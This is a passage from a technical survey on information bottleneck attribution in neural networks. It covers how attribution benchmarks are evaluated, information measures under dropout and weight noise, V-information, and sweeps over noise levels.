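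Degradation and Sensitivity-n test what happens when parts of the image are missing, but they replace pixels with a constant (zero for Sensitivity-n), whereas IBA's fit uses noise in a hidden layer. A score that does well under a different replacement is more credible, but a failure may only mean that the two replacements affect the network differently.

The degradation result also merges two of the claims into one figure. Removing the lowest-scoring tiles first tests whether the remaining tiles are enough, while removing the highest-scoring tiles first tests whether the output changes. A method that is good at finding sufficient regions can therefore get the same result as one that is good at finding regions whose removal changes the output. IBA's strong results in 2020 would be easier to interpret with a separate figure for each removal order.

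The *AttributionLab* study used networks with hand-set weights, so the researchers knew which pixels mattered and could measure how far a network's reaction to unfamiliar images distorts such tests. The main network counts the pixels of several colours and outputs the most common one. In one version, any colour outside the expected set also activates extra channels with random connections, to imitate a trained network's unpredictable response to unfamiliar inputs.

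The researchers then used each benchmark to rank attribution methods and compared these rankings with the true ranking. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Benchmark | Without the extra channels | With the extra channels |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion, which adds the highest-scoring pixels first, was almost useless when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours. Sensitivity-n was more reliable, and IBA did well on it for large areas, which slightly strengthens the case for IBA.

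IBA, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations all passed the comparison with the known pixels when only pixels that support the answer were counted. *AttributionLab* describes IBA as relatively the most faithful of the three in this respect. This is some of the best evidence that IBA's high scores can identify what a network uses. However, the researchers built the network so that adding or removing any relevant pixel changes the output by the same amount. The test therefore leaves out redundancy, the case in which IBA is most likely to miss something.

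### Information in the shape of the removed area

Retraining the classifier on the altered images deals with unfamiliar inputs but introduces another source of error. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) show in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the retrained classifier may recognise the class from the shape of the removed area. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. An attribution method that correctly marks the object for removal leaves a hole in the same place, and the retrained classifier can use the hole's position to find the answer. Its accuracy stays high, so a good attribution method scores poorly on the test.

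Let C be the class, M the pattern of removed pixels, and x′ the image after something has filled the gaps. Rong and colleagues divide the information available to the retrained classifier as follows:

I(x′;C) = I(x′;C|M) + I(M;C) − I(M;C|x′)

The test should measure I(x′;C|M), the information in the remaining pixel values. I(M;C) is the information in the shape of the removed area. The subtracted term offsets I(M;C) if the filled image conceals that shape, but if a recognisable fill value reveals it, the subtracted term is zero and I(M;C) counts in full.

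Using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the patterns alone, without any pixel values. For one attribution method, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a classifier trained on the complete images.

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them at once. It then adds a little noise so that a classifier can't learn to recognise the filled areas.

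The ranking of the methods depended on how removed pixels were filled in. Among four variants of Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad is the one that averages over noisy copies of the image. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, it ranked last of the four with a fixed fill value and first with noisy linear imputation. The table shows how well the rankings of all eight tested methods agreed under different procedures.

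| Rankings compared | Fixed fill value | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed value, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings. Noisy linear imputation made the rankings fairly consistent and retraining largely unnecessary. Rong and colleagues also point out that perfect agreement between the two orders may not be desirable, since a method could be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels.

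IBA was not among the eight methods, so these figures don't show how the change would affect its rank. But they make its good result in the InputIBA study's retraining test harder to interpret. IBA's smooth, coarse patterns may reveal less about the class than patterns that trace an object's edges, and this would also make accuracy fall sooner. Repeating the test with noisy linear imputation would help show how much of the result this explains.

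### Conditional claims and direct tests

A bottleneck score can still support a useful claim that the network gives a particular answer even when noise replaces certain components, as long as the claim specifies the input, the noise and the layer. Suppose a classifier still diagnoses Covid-19 when noise replaces the lungs in a scan and leaves only a hospital's mark in the corner. This would be a serious concern even if the classifier also uses the lungs when no noise is added, because the mark alone can produce the diagnosis.

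Analysts can also use scores to choose which components to intervene on directly. An IBA heatmap takes 100 runs of the network, while replacing each position of a 28 × 28 grid separately takes 784, and replacing every pair takes more than 300,000. By fitting a mask, analysts can search for combinations with far fewer runs, then test a few candidates individually and together.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a general reason to include the direct test. They prove that attribution methods with two common properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. These methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory. One property is completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. IBA's scores in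 bits don't do this, so the theorem doesn't apply to IBA. But Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that once the task is concretely defined, simply evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many complex attribution methods. Finding out whether the output changes without a component is a concretely defined task.

Choosing components by score alone would miss the copy that scored zero. To look for such backups, the analyst can permanently replace the highest-scoring component with noise and fit the mask again. In the example with two copies, B would then receive a high score. Replacing A alone, B alone, and then both would confirm that either copy is enough and that the network needs at least one.

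For longer lists, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses comprehensiveness, which removes the highest-scoring features cumulatively and averages the relative change in output over all the steps. This tests whether removing the features matters, but the result again depends on what replaces them, which in that study was the model's embedding of a whitespace character.

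Anyone who publishes a bottleneck score should specify the layer, any smoothing, and the noise model, including its mean, scale, shape and correlations and the data used to estimate them. A score applies to a position in that layer. Zhang and colleagues found that IBA does not show which input words matter in recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, because it identifies important features only in the hidden layer.

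To interpret a bottleneck heatmap, a reader needs the network's output before and after masking as well as the value of β. In *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), Wang, Rudner and Wilson found that M2IB heatmaps showed similar relative importance whether β was so small that nearly everything got through or so large that nearly everything was discarded. The heatmap alone therefore doesn't show whether masking preserved the network's output.

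The meaning of a heatmap also depends on which quantity it shows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, describes IBA's attribution as the noise scale at each location, but Schulz and colleagues use the KL divergence summed over channels. If a second network predicts the mask, as in IBA's Readout Bottleneck, that network needs validation too. The taxonomy makes this point about an earlier mask predictor.

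The analyst should start repeated runs from different random seeds and report the scores from each run as well as their average. The analyst should also test the main conclusions with a second replacement, such as zero, the mean or activations from another input. If a component matters when replaced with zero but not when replaced with matched noise, it probably supplies something that all the inputs have in common, as C does in the example.

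## Noise with a source other than the analyst's choice

A full description of the noise model makes a bottleneck score reproducible, but another analyst could still choose different noise and get a different score. Researchers have therefore tried to derive the noise from the network's training or weights, or to do without noise and limit how the information may be read. Each approach removes part of the arbitrariness but introduces a new choice.

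### Randomness in ordinary use

Some systems are random whenever they run. A language model, for example, usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes. Suppose a model writes "heads" or "tails" with equal probability and later repeats the same word nine times out of ten. The two words then share 0.53 bits of information, and calculating this requires no noise model.

We learn little about the layers from this randomness, however. If a later layer has different activations after "heads" than after "tails", it carries exactly 1 bit about the first word, however the model uses that word. The exact information is finite but constant across such layers, as it was for a finite dataset. The value can differ between layers only if the randomness affects the activations themselves.

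### Noise present in training

The network that Alemi and colleagues trained contains a layer that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each input instead of a single value. The network then draws the activation from the corresponding normal distribution. Training adjusts both numbers, so the optimiser decides how much noise each input receives. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) writes out the usual choices, in which the reference distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 for every activation. The information penalty for one activation with mean m and standard deviation s is then

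½(m² + s² − 1) − ln s

in nats. This removes the dependence on units that fixed noise created. Suppose the input x is standard normal and the layer outputs the mean w·x with noise of standard deviation w/10. The exact information is 3.33 bits for every w, but the average penalty is 5.93 bits at w = 0.1, 3.33 at w = 1 and 72 at w = 10. Training therefore favours a w close to 1, where the penalty nearly equals the exact information.

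The analyst still chooses the layer, its width, a normal distribution for the noise, and β, which sets how much noise results from the optimisation. As in IBA, the penalty can exceed the exact information when the activations are correlated.

Dropout is a more common source of noise. During training, it multiplies each activation by a random number, usually 0 or 1, to reduce overfitting. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved that this usual form does not make I(X;T) finite, and they call any finite estimate for such a network "infinitely wrong". If dropout keeps each of two units with probability ½, both activations pass unchanged, with all their digits, a quarter of the time. The information in those digits is infinite, and not knowing which units dropout removed can hide at most 1 bit per unit, so the total remains infinite.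 For any other random pattern of zeros and ones, they show that the information is either infinite or, if the pattern always cuts the layer off from the input, zero.

Multiplying by a continuous random number makes the information finite under fairly mild conditions. In Gaussian dropout the multiplier is normal with mean 1 and a fixed standard deviation σ, so an activation f receives noise of standard deviation σ|f|. When f is close to zero, the noise nearly vanishes and the network passes on many more digits of f. The total information stays finite as long as the average of ln|f| over nonzero activations is finite, which requires that activations are not extremely close to zero too often. For an activation spread evenly between 0 and 1, the small values add only 1.44 bits on average.

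Adilova, Geiger and Fischer show that this condition holds for ReLU networks whenever the inputs are bounded and have a bounded density. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid. Because the noise passes to later layers, those layers also have finite information about the input, and in networks without skip connections this information cannot increase from layer to layer.

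Multiplicative noise grows in proportion to the activation, so the exact information does not change with the units of a layer, but it does depend on where zero lies. If an activation has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10, dropout with σ = 0.3 adds noise about three times as large as the variation between inputs. With a mean of 100, the noise would be about 30 times as large. In a network trained with the noise, this dependence on zero is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the later layers receive the noisy activation and training would penalise such a large mean.

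Achille and Soatto's *Information Dropout* (2016) combines multiplicative noise with a learned amount for each input. The logarithm of the multiplier is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x), which the network computes from the input. The reference distribution depends on the activation function. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, it is log-normal, and the penalty for an activation f is

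½(α² + (ln f)² − 1) − ln α

The version printed by Adilova, Geiger and Fischer leaves out (ln f)², apparently by mistake. For f = 3 and α = 0.5, the full formula gives 1.33 bits and the printed one 0.46. For nonzero ReLU activations, the reference distribution has the same density at every value of the activation's logarithm, so its total probability is infinite. The density is therefore an arbitrary constant, and changing it adds a fixed amount to the penalty. This doesn't affect which network minimises the penalty, so the penalty can still guide training, but it does not give a definite number of bits.

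*Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* shows how much the choice of estimator still matters when the true value is finite. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, I(X;T) fell during training when measured with an estimator designed for the known dropout noise, whereas binning showed no compression in the same kind of network. The new estimates were often orders of magnitude larger than I(T;Y), so Adilova, Geiger and Fischer doubt that compression explains accuracy on new data. In networks with information dropout, β seemed to determine how much information remained at the end of training. At one setting of β, a network with a quarter of the filters showed no compression, and its information rose to about the level to which the full-size network's had fallen.

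The 2026 study trained about 500 networks of eight designs, some with Gaussian dropout and some with the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck, whose reference distribution depends on the label. It compared information with how tightly the activations clustered by class. Goldfeld and colleagues had found that information fell as clusters tightened, but in this study information tended to be higher when clusters were tighter. The rank correlation between information and cluster looseness was −0.75 on the training data for the bottleneck networks and −0.46 for the dropout networks.

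A simple model from the same study shows how this can happen. If the activations within a class have standard deviation s before the noise is added, and the noise has standard deviation σ, each activation carries ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits beyond the class. Tight clusters with s = 0.1 carry 3.33 bits if σ = 0.01, while loose ones with s = 1 carry 0.5 bits if σ = 1. Tighter clusters mean less information when every network has the same noise, but not necessarily when each network learns its own. The direction of the relation also depended on training. In two sets of dropout networks that differed in one training setting, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.37. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues suspect that how well the networks generalise affects both quantities, but they do not test this. They also warn that estimates for wide layers can be very sensitive to the estimator.

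All these measurements describe a network running with its noise on. The 2026 study left dropout on while measuring, but people usually turn it off in ordinary use, and the exact information then becomes infinite or constant again. Training with noise is a good reason to expect a network to tolerate noise of that size, but it does not show that the network ignores differences smaller than the noise once the noise is off.

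### Fitting the noise after training

The scale of the noise can also come from a trained network. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, trained 540 ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise only for the analysis. For each layer, they chose the noise level that made the observed activations most probable, while requiring the estimated information to fall from layer to layer. Exact mutual information would never rise with depth, so this requirement is reasonable, but it makes the measured decline an assumption of the method.

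With these noise levels, networks whose layers had more information on average also had a larger gap between training and test loss, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The fitted levels predicted the gap better than levels based on each layer's largest activation. This is decent evidence that fitted noise measures something relevant to overfitting, although it doesn't show which components a network uses.

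Kawaguchi and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss that penalizes coarse bins. The bound is the sum of a term that grows with the binned information and 2C, where C is the most that binning can change the network's loss on any example. Larger bins lower the information but raise C. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance in the layer, C is at most L times the radius of a bin. When all activations in a layer double and the next layer halves them, L halves, so doubling the bin radius leaves this limit on C unchanged. The bin size then depends on how sensitive the later layers are, which is a much better basis than the size of the activations alone.

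They conclude that this makes the choice of bin size no longer arbitrary. That is true for the bound, since every bin size gives a valid limit and one can take the lowest. But the bin size that best limits the test loss may not be the best for explaining a layer. A single L also has to cover the most sensitive direction in the layer, so the bins may be far too fine in directions that later layers ignore.

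### Noise in the weights

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, put the noise in the weights instead of the activations. Their starting point is that a weight holds little information if one can disturb it without raising the loss. They choose a distribution P over weights before seeing the training data and a distribution Q afterwards, and look for the Q that minimises

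(average loss with weights drawn from Q) + β·KL(Q‖P)

The information in the weights at level β is KL(Q‖P) for the best Q. A wide Q needs few bits but may raise the loss, and β sets how much extra loss is accepted for each bit saved. If P is the average of Q over all possible training sets, the expected number of bits is the mutual information between the weights and the training set. When there is only one training set, as is usually the case, Achille and colleagues take both P and Q to be normal, with Q centred on the trained weights.

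For a very wide P, the best noise then has covariance βF⁻¹. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's output probabilities. Weights that matter get little noise and weights that don't get a lot. The effective information in the activations is the information that survives this noise:

I_eff(X;T) = I(X; T computed with the noisy weights)

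Effective information comes closer than the other measures to capturing what a network uses. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output, so they get very large noise and the unit keeps little effective information. Achille and colleagues accept that a network may retain other details about the input, but argue that the trained classifier has no access to them.

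The small network from earlier, which computes h = w·x and then divides by w, shows both the strength and the weakness of this definition. Suppose the network's prediction is normal with variance 1 around its output. If only w is noisy and β = 0.01, the prescribed noise has a standard deviation of w/10. The noisy h then carries about 4.2 bits about x for every w, so the result no longer depends on units.

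But the next layer's weight, v = 1/w, should be noisy as well. Doubling w and halving v leaves the output unchanged, so F is zero in that direction and has no inverse, and the formula would give infinite noise. A P of finite width λ prevents this, but then λ determines the noise. With λ = 1, the noise on w has a standard deviation of about 71 percent of w when w = 1 and 10 percent when w = 10, so the noise again depends on the units. Every ReLU unit can be rescaled in a similar way, because doubling its incoming weights and its constant and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

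Achille and colleagues acknowledge that P and Q are arbitrary and compare choosing them to choosing a unit of measurement. But changing λ does not multiply every measurement by the same factor, as changing a unit would.

An alternative is to draw the weights from a tempered posterior near the trained ones. This distribution gives each set of weights a probability proportional to

P(w)·exp(−loss(w)/τ)

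where the temperature τ controls how much extra loss is acceptable. If the loss rises quadratically around the trained weights, this is nearly the same normal noise as before, with τ in place of β. Further away it follows the real shape of the loss, which the Fisher matrix only approximates. The analyst has to choose τ, P and the size of the neighbourhood. The tolerated loss can guide the choice of τ, because each weight that matters adds about τ/2 to the average loss. With a million such weights, an average increase of 0.01 corresponds to τ = 0.00000002.

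The main objection is that this approach measures a collection of networks instead of the one under study. Under the full posterior, other likely weights may compute one activation from another using a circuit in a different part of the network. They may also swap two hidden units, so that "unit 3" refers to something else in each draw, and the average over such draws does not describe any single network. Staying close to the trained weights avoids most swaps, but two nearby networks with the same loss could still compute an activation differently. The analyst could also keep only weights that preserve the circuit or feature of interest, but would then have to specify in advance part of what the measurement was supposed to reveal.

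The objection is strongest for infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks. Shwartz-Ziv reports tractable formulas for many information quantities in this setting, but they describe a whole family of networks and cannot single out a unit or attention head in a particular one.

Kawaguchi and colleagues used weight noise to study how much a training procedure overfits its training set, a question for which an ensemble is appropriate. Low information in a layer does not rule out overfitting, because the weights that compute the layer may have memorised the data. Their bound therefore adds the information between those weights and the training set to the information in the layer. They estimated the weight term from a normal distribution fitted to the weights reached during training. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the layers' sums had a linear correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss, compared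 with 0.71 for the lowest information in a layer alone.

### Limiting the reader

Noise makes information finite by destroying fine differences. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, leave the data intact and limit the models that may read it. Let V be a set of allowed models, each of which takes T and assigns probabilities to the values of Y. H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average of log₂(1/probability given to the true Y) that any model in V achieves. H_V(Y) is the same for models that receive no input. The V-information is the improvement:

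I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

V must include models that ignore T, so the result is never negative. If V contains every possible model, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose T consists of two independent random bits, a and b, and Y is a. We can scramble T by keeping b and replacing a with a bit that is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they don't. The original T can be recovered exactly, so the mutual information with Y is still 1 bit. The table shows the V-information for different sets of readers.

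| Allowed readers | Original pair (bits) | Scrambled pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Models that look at one of the two bits | 1 | 0 |
| Models that apply a sigmoid to a weighted sum | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 1 | 1 |

Neither scrambled bit alone gives any information about a, and no weighted sum of the two bits separates the two cases. The two pairs also differ under noise, but less sharply. If each bit flips with probability 0.1, the original pair carries 0.53 bits of information about Y and the scrambled pair carries 0.32.

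Processing can therefore increase V-information, although the data processing inequality rules out such an increase in mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which makes a message's topic easier to predict. In the reversible classifier i-RevNet, V-information with linear readers should rise from block to block while mutual information stays the same. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently simple V, the estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

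The choice of V now replaces the choice of noise. If V contains all models, every layer that keeps the inputs distinct scores the same. Allowing only the network's own later layers also gives every layer the same score, because running the rest of the network from any layer produces the same output. Scores can change between layers only if V is something in between, such as linear models or small networks trained from scratch. Linear models are a reasonable convention, but nothing in the network makes them the correct choice.

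The analyst may again have to choose a scale when the target is continuous, as when the reader has to reconstruct the pixels. Xu and colleagues consider linear readers whose predictions are normal distributions with variance ½, and show that the V-information equals the variance explained. If the predictions had variance s², the V-information would be the explained variance divided by 2s², in nats. Halving s² would therefore double the score without changing how much variance the reader explains.

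*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version of V-information for single examples. It compares the probability that the best reader with the input gives to the true answer with the probability that the best reader without the input gives. If the reader without the input gives 0.5 and the reader with it gives 0.9, the score is 0.85 bits. If the reader with the input gives only 0.2, the score is −1.32 bits. Unlike IBA's scores, this one can be negative, which happens when the input makes the true answer less probable. But it measures the information that a separately trained reader can extract, which the network itself may not use.

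### Sweeping over noise levels

An analyst who cannot justify one noise level can report the results for all of them. For a layer or component with activations T = f(X), define

I_σ(X;T) = I(X; T + σε)

where ε is independent normal noise with variance 1 in every activation. This gives a curve over σ instead of a single number. The 2025 diffusion method described earlier also combines many noise levels, but it integrates over them to get one score, which hides how the result changes with σ.

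The table compares two components. One has a single activation with standard deviation 10, and the other has ten independent activations, each with standard deviation 1. All the activations are normally distributed.

| σ | One large activation (bits) | Ten small activations (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.64 | 33.29 |

The curves cross at σ ≈ 1.45, so which component carries more information depends on the noise level. Under very large noise, the information is nearly proportional to the total variance of the activations, which is 100 for the first component and 10 for the second. Under very small noise, it depends mainly on how many independent directions the activations vary in. If one component has more variance and the other varies in more directions, the curves must cross. With a finite dataset of n inputs whose activations are distinct, both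 curves instead approach log₂ n as σ goes to zero.

Component A carries at least as much information about the input as component B at every σ if each pair of inputs is at least as far apart in A as in B. One can then move the activations gradually from their arrangement in A to their arrangement in B, using extra dimensions if necessary, without ever increasing the distance between any two of them. This never makes the inputs easier to tell apart under noise. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and an analyst can check it on a dataset without estimating any information.

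Unlike results from noise matched to each activation, the results of a sweep don't depend on rotations, because the noise has the same size in every direction. They still depend on units. In the small network with w = 0.1, the next layer's curve lies above that of h at every σ, even though the next layer is computed from h alone. A consistent order is therefore only meaningful if the components share a scale. Heads that add their outputs to the same residual stream more plausibly share a scale than layers separated by learned weights.

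A sweep also does not show information being lost from layer to layer. In a deterministic network with successive layers T₁ and T₂, I_σ(X;T₂) always equals I_σ(T₁;T₂), even though the path to T₂ is longer from the input X than from T₁. Both are the entropy of the noisy T₂ minus the entropy of the noise, because X and T₁ each determine T₂ exactly. Geiger notes that such an estimate depends on the network only through the entropy of the noisy activations, not on how the network computed them.

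Information about the input x declines from layer to layer only if the noise passes through the network, as it did in Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments. An example is a network whose two layers, T₁ and T₂, each copy a standard normal x. If the analyst adds noise of standard deviation 0.1 only when measuring T₂, the noisy T₂ carries 3.33 bits about x and 3.33 bits about T₁. If each layer instead adds noise of that size to its output before passing it on, the noisy T₂ carries 3.34 bits about the noisy T₁ but only 2.84 bits about x. Dropout left on at every layer produces this kind of loss, and noise in the weights can too.
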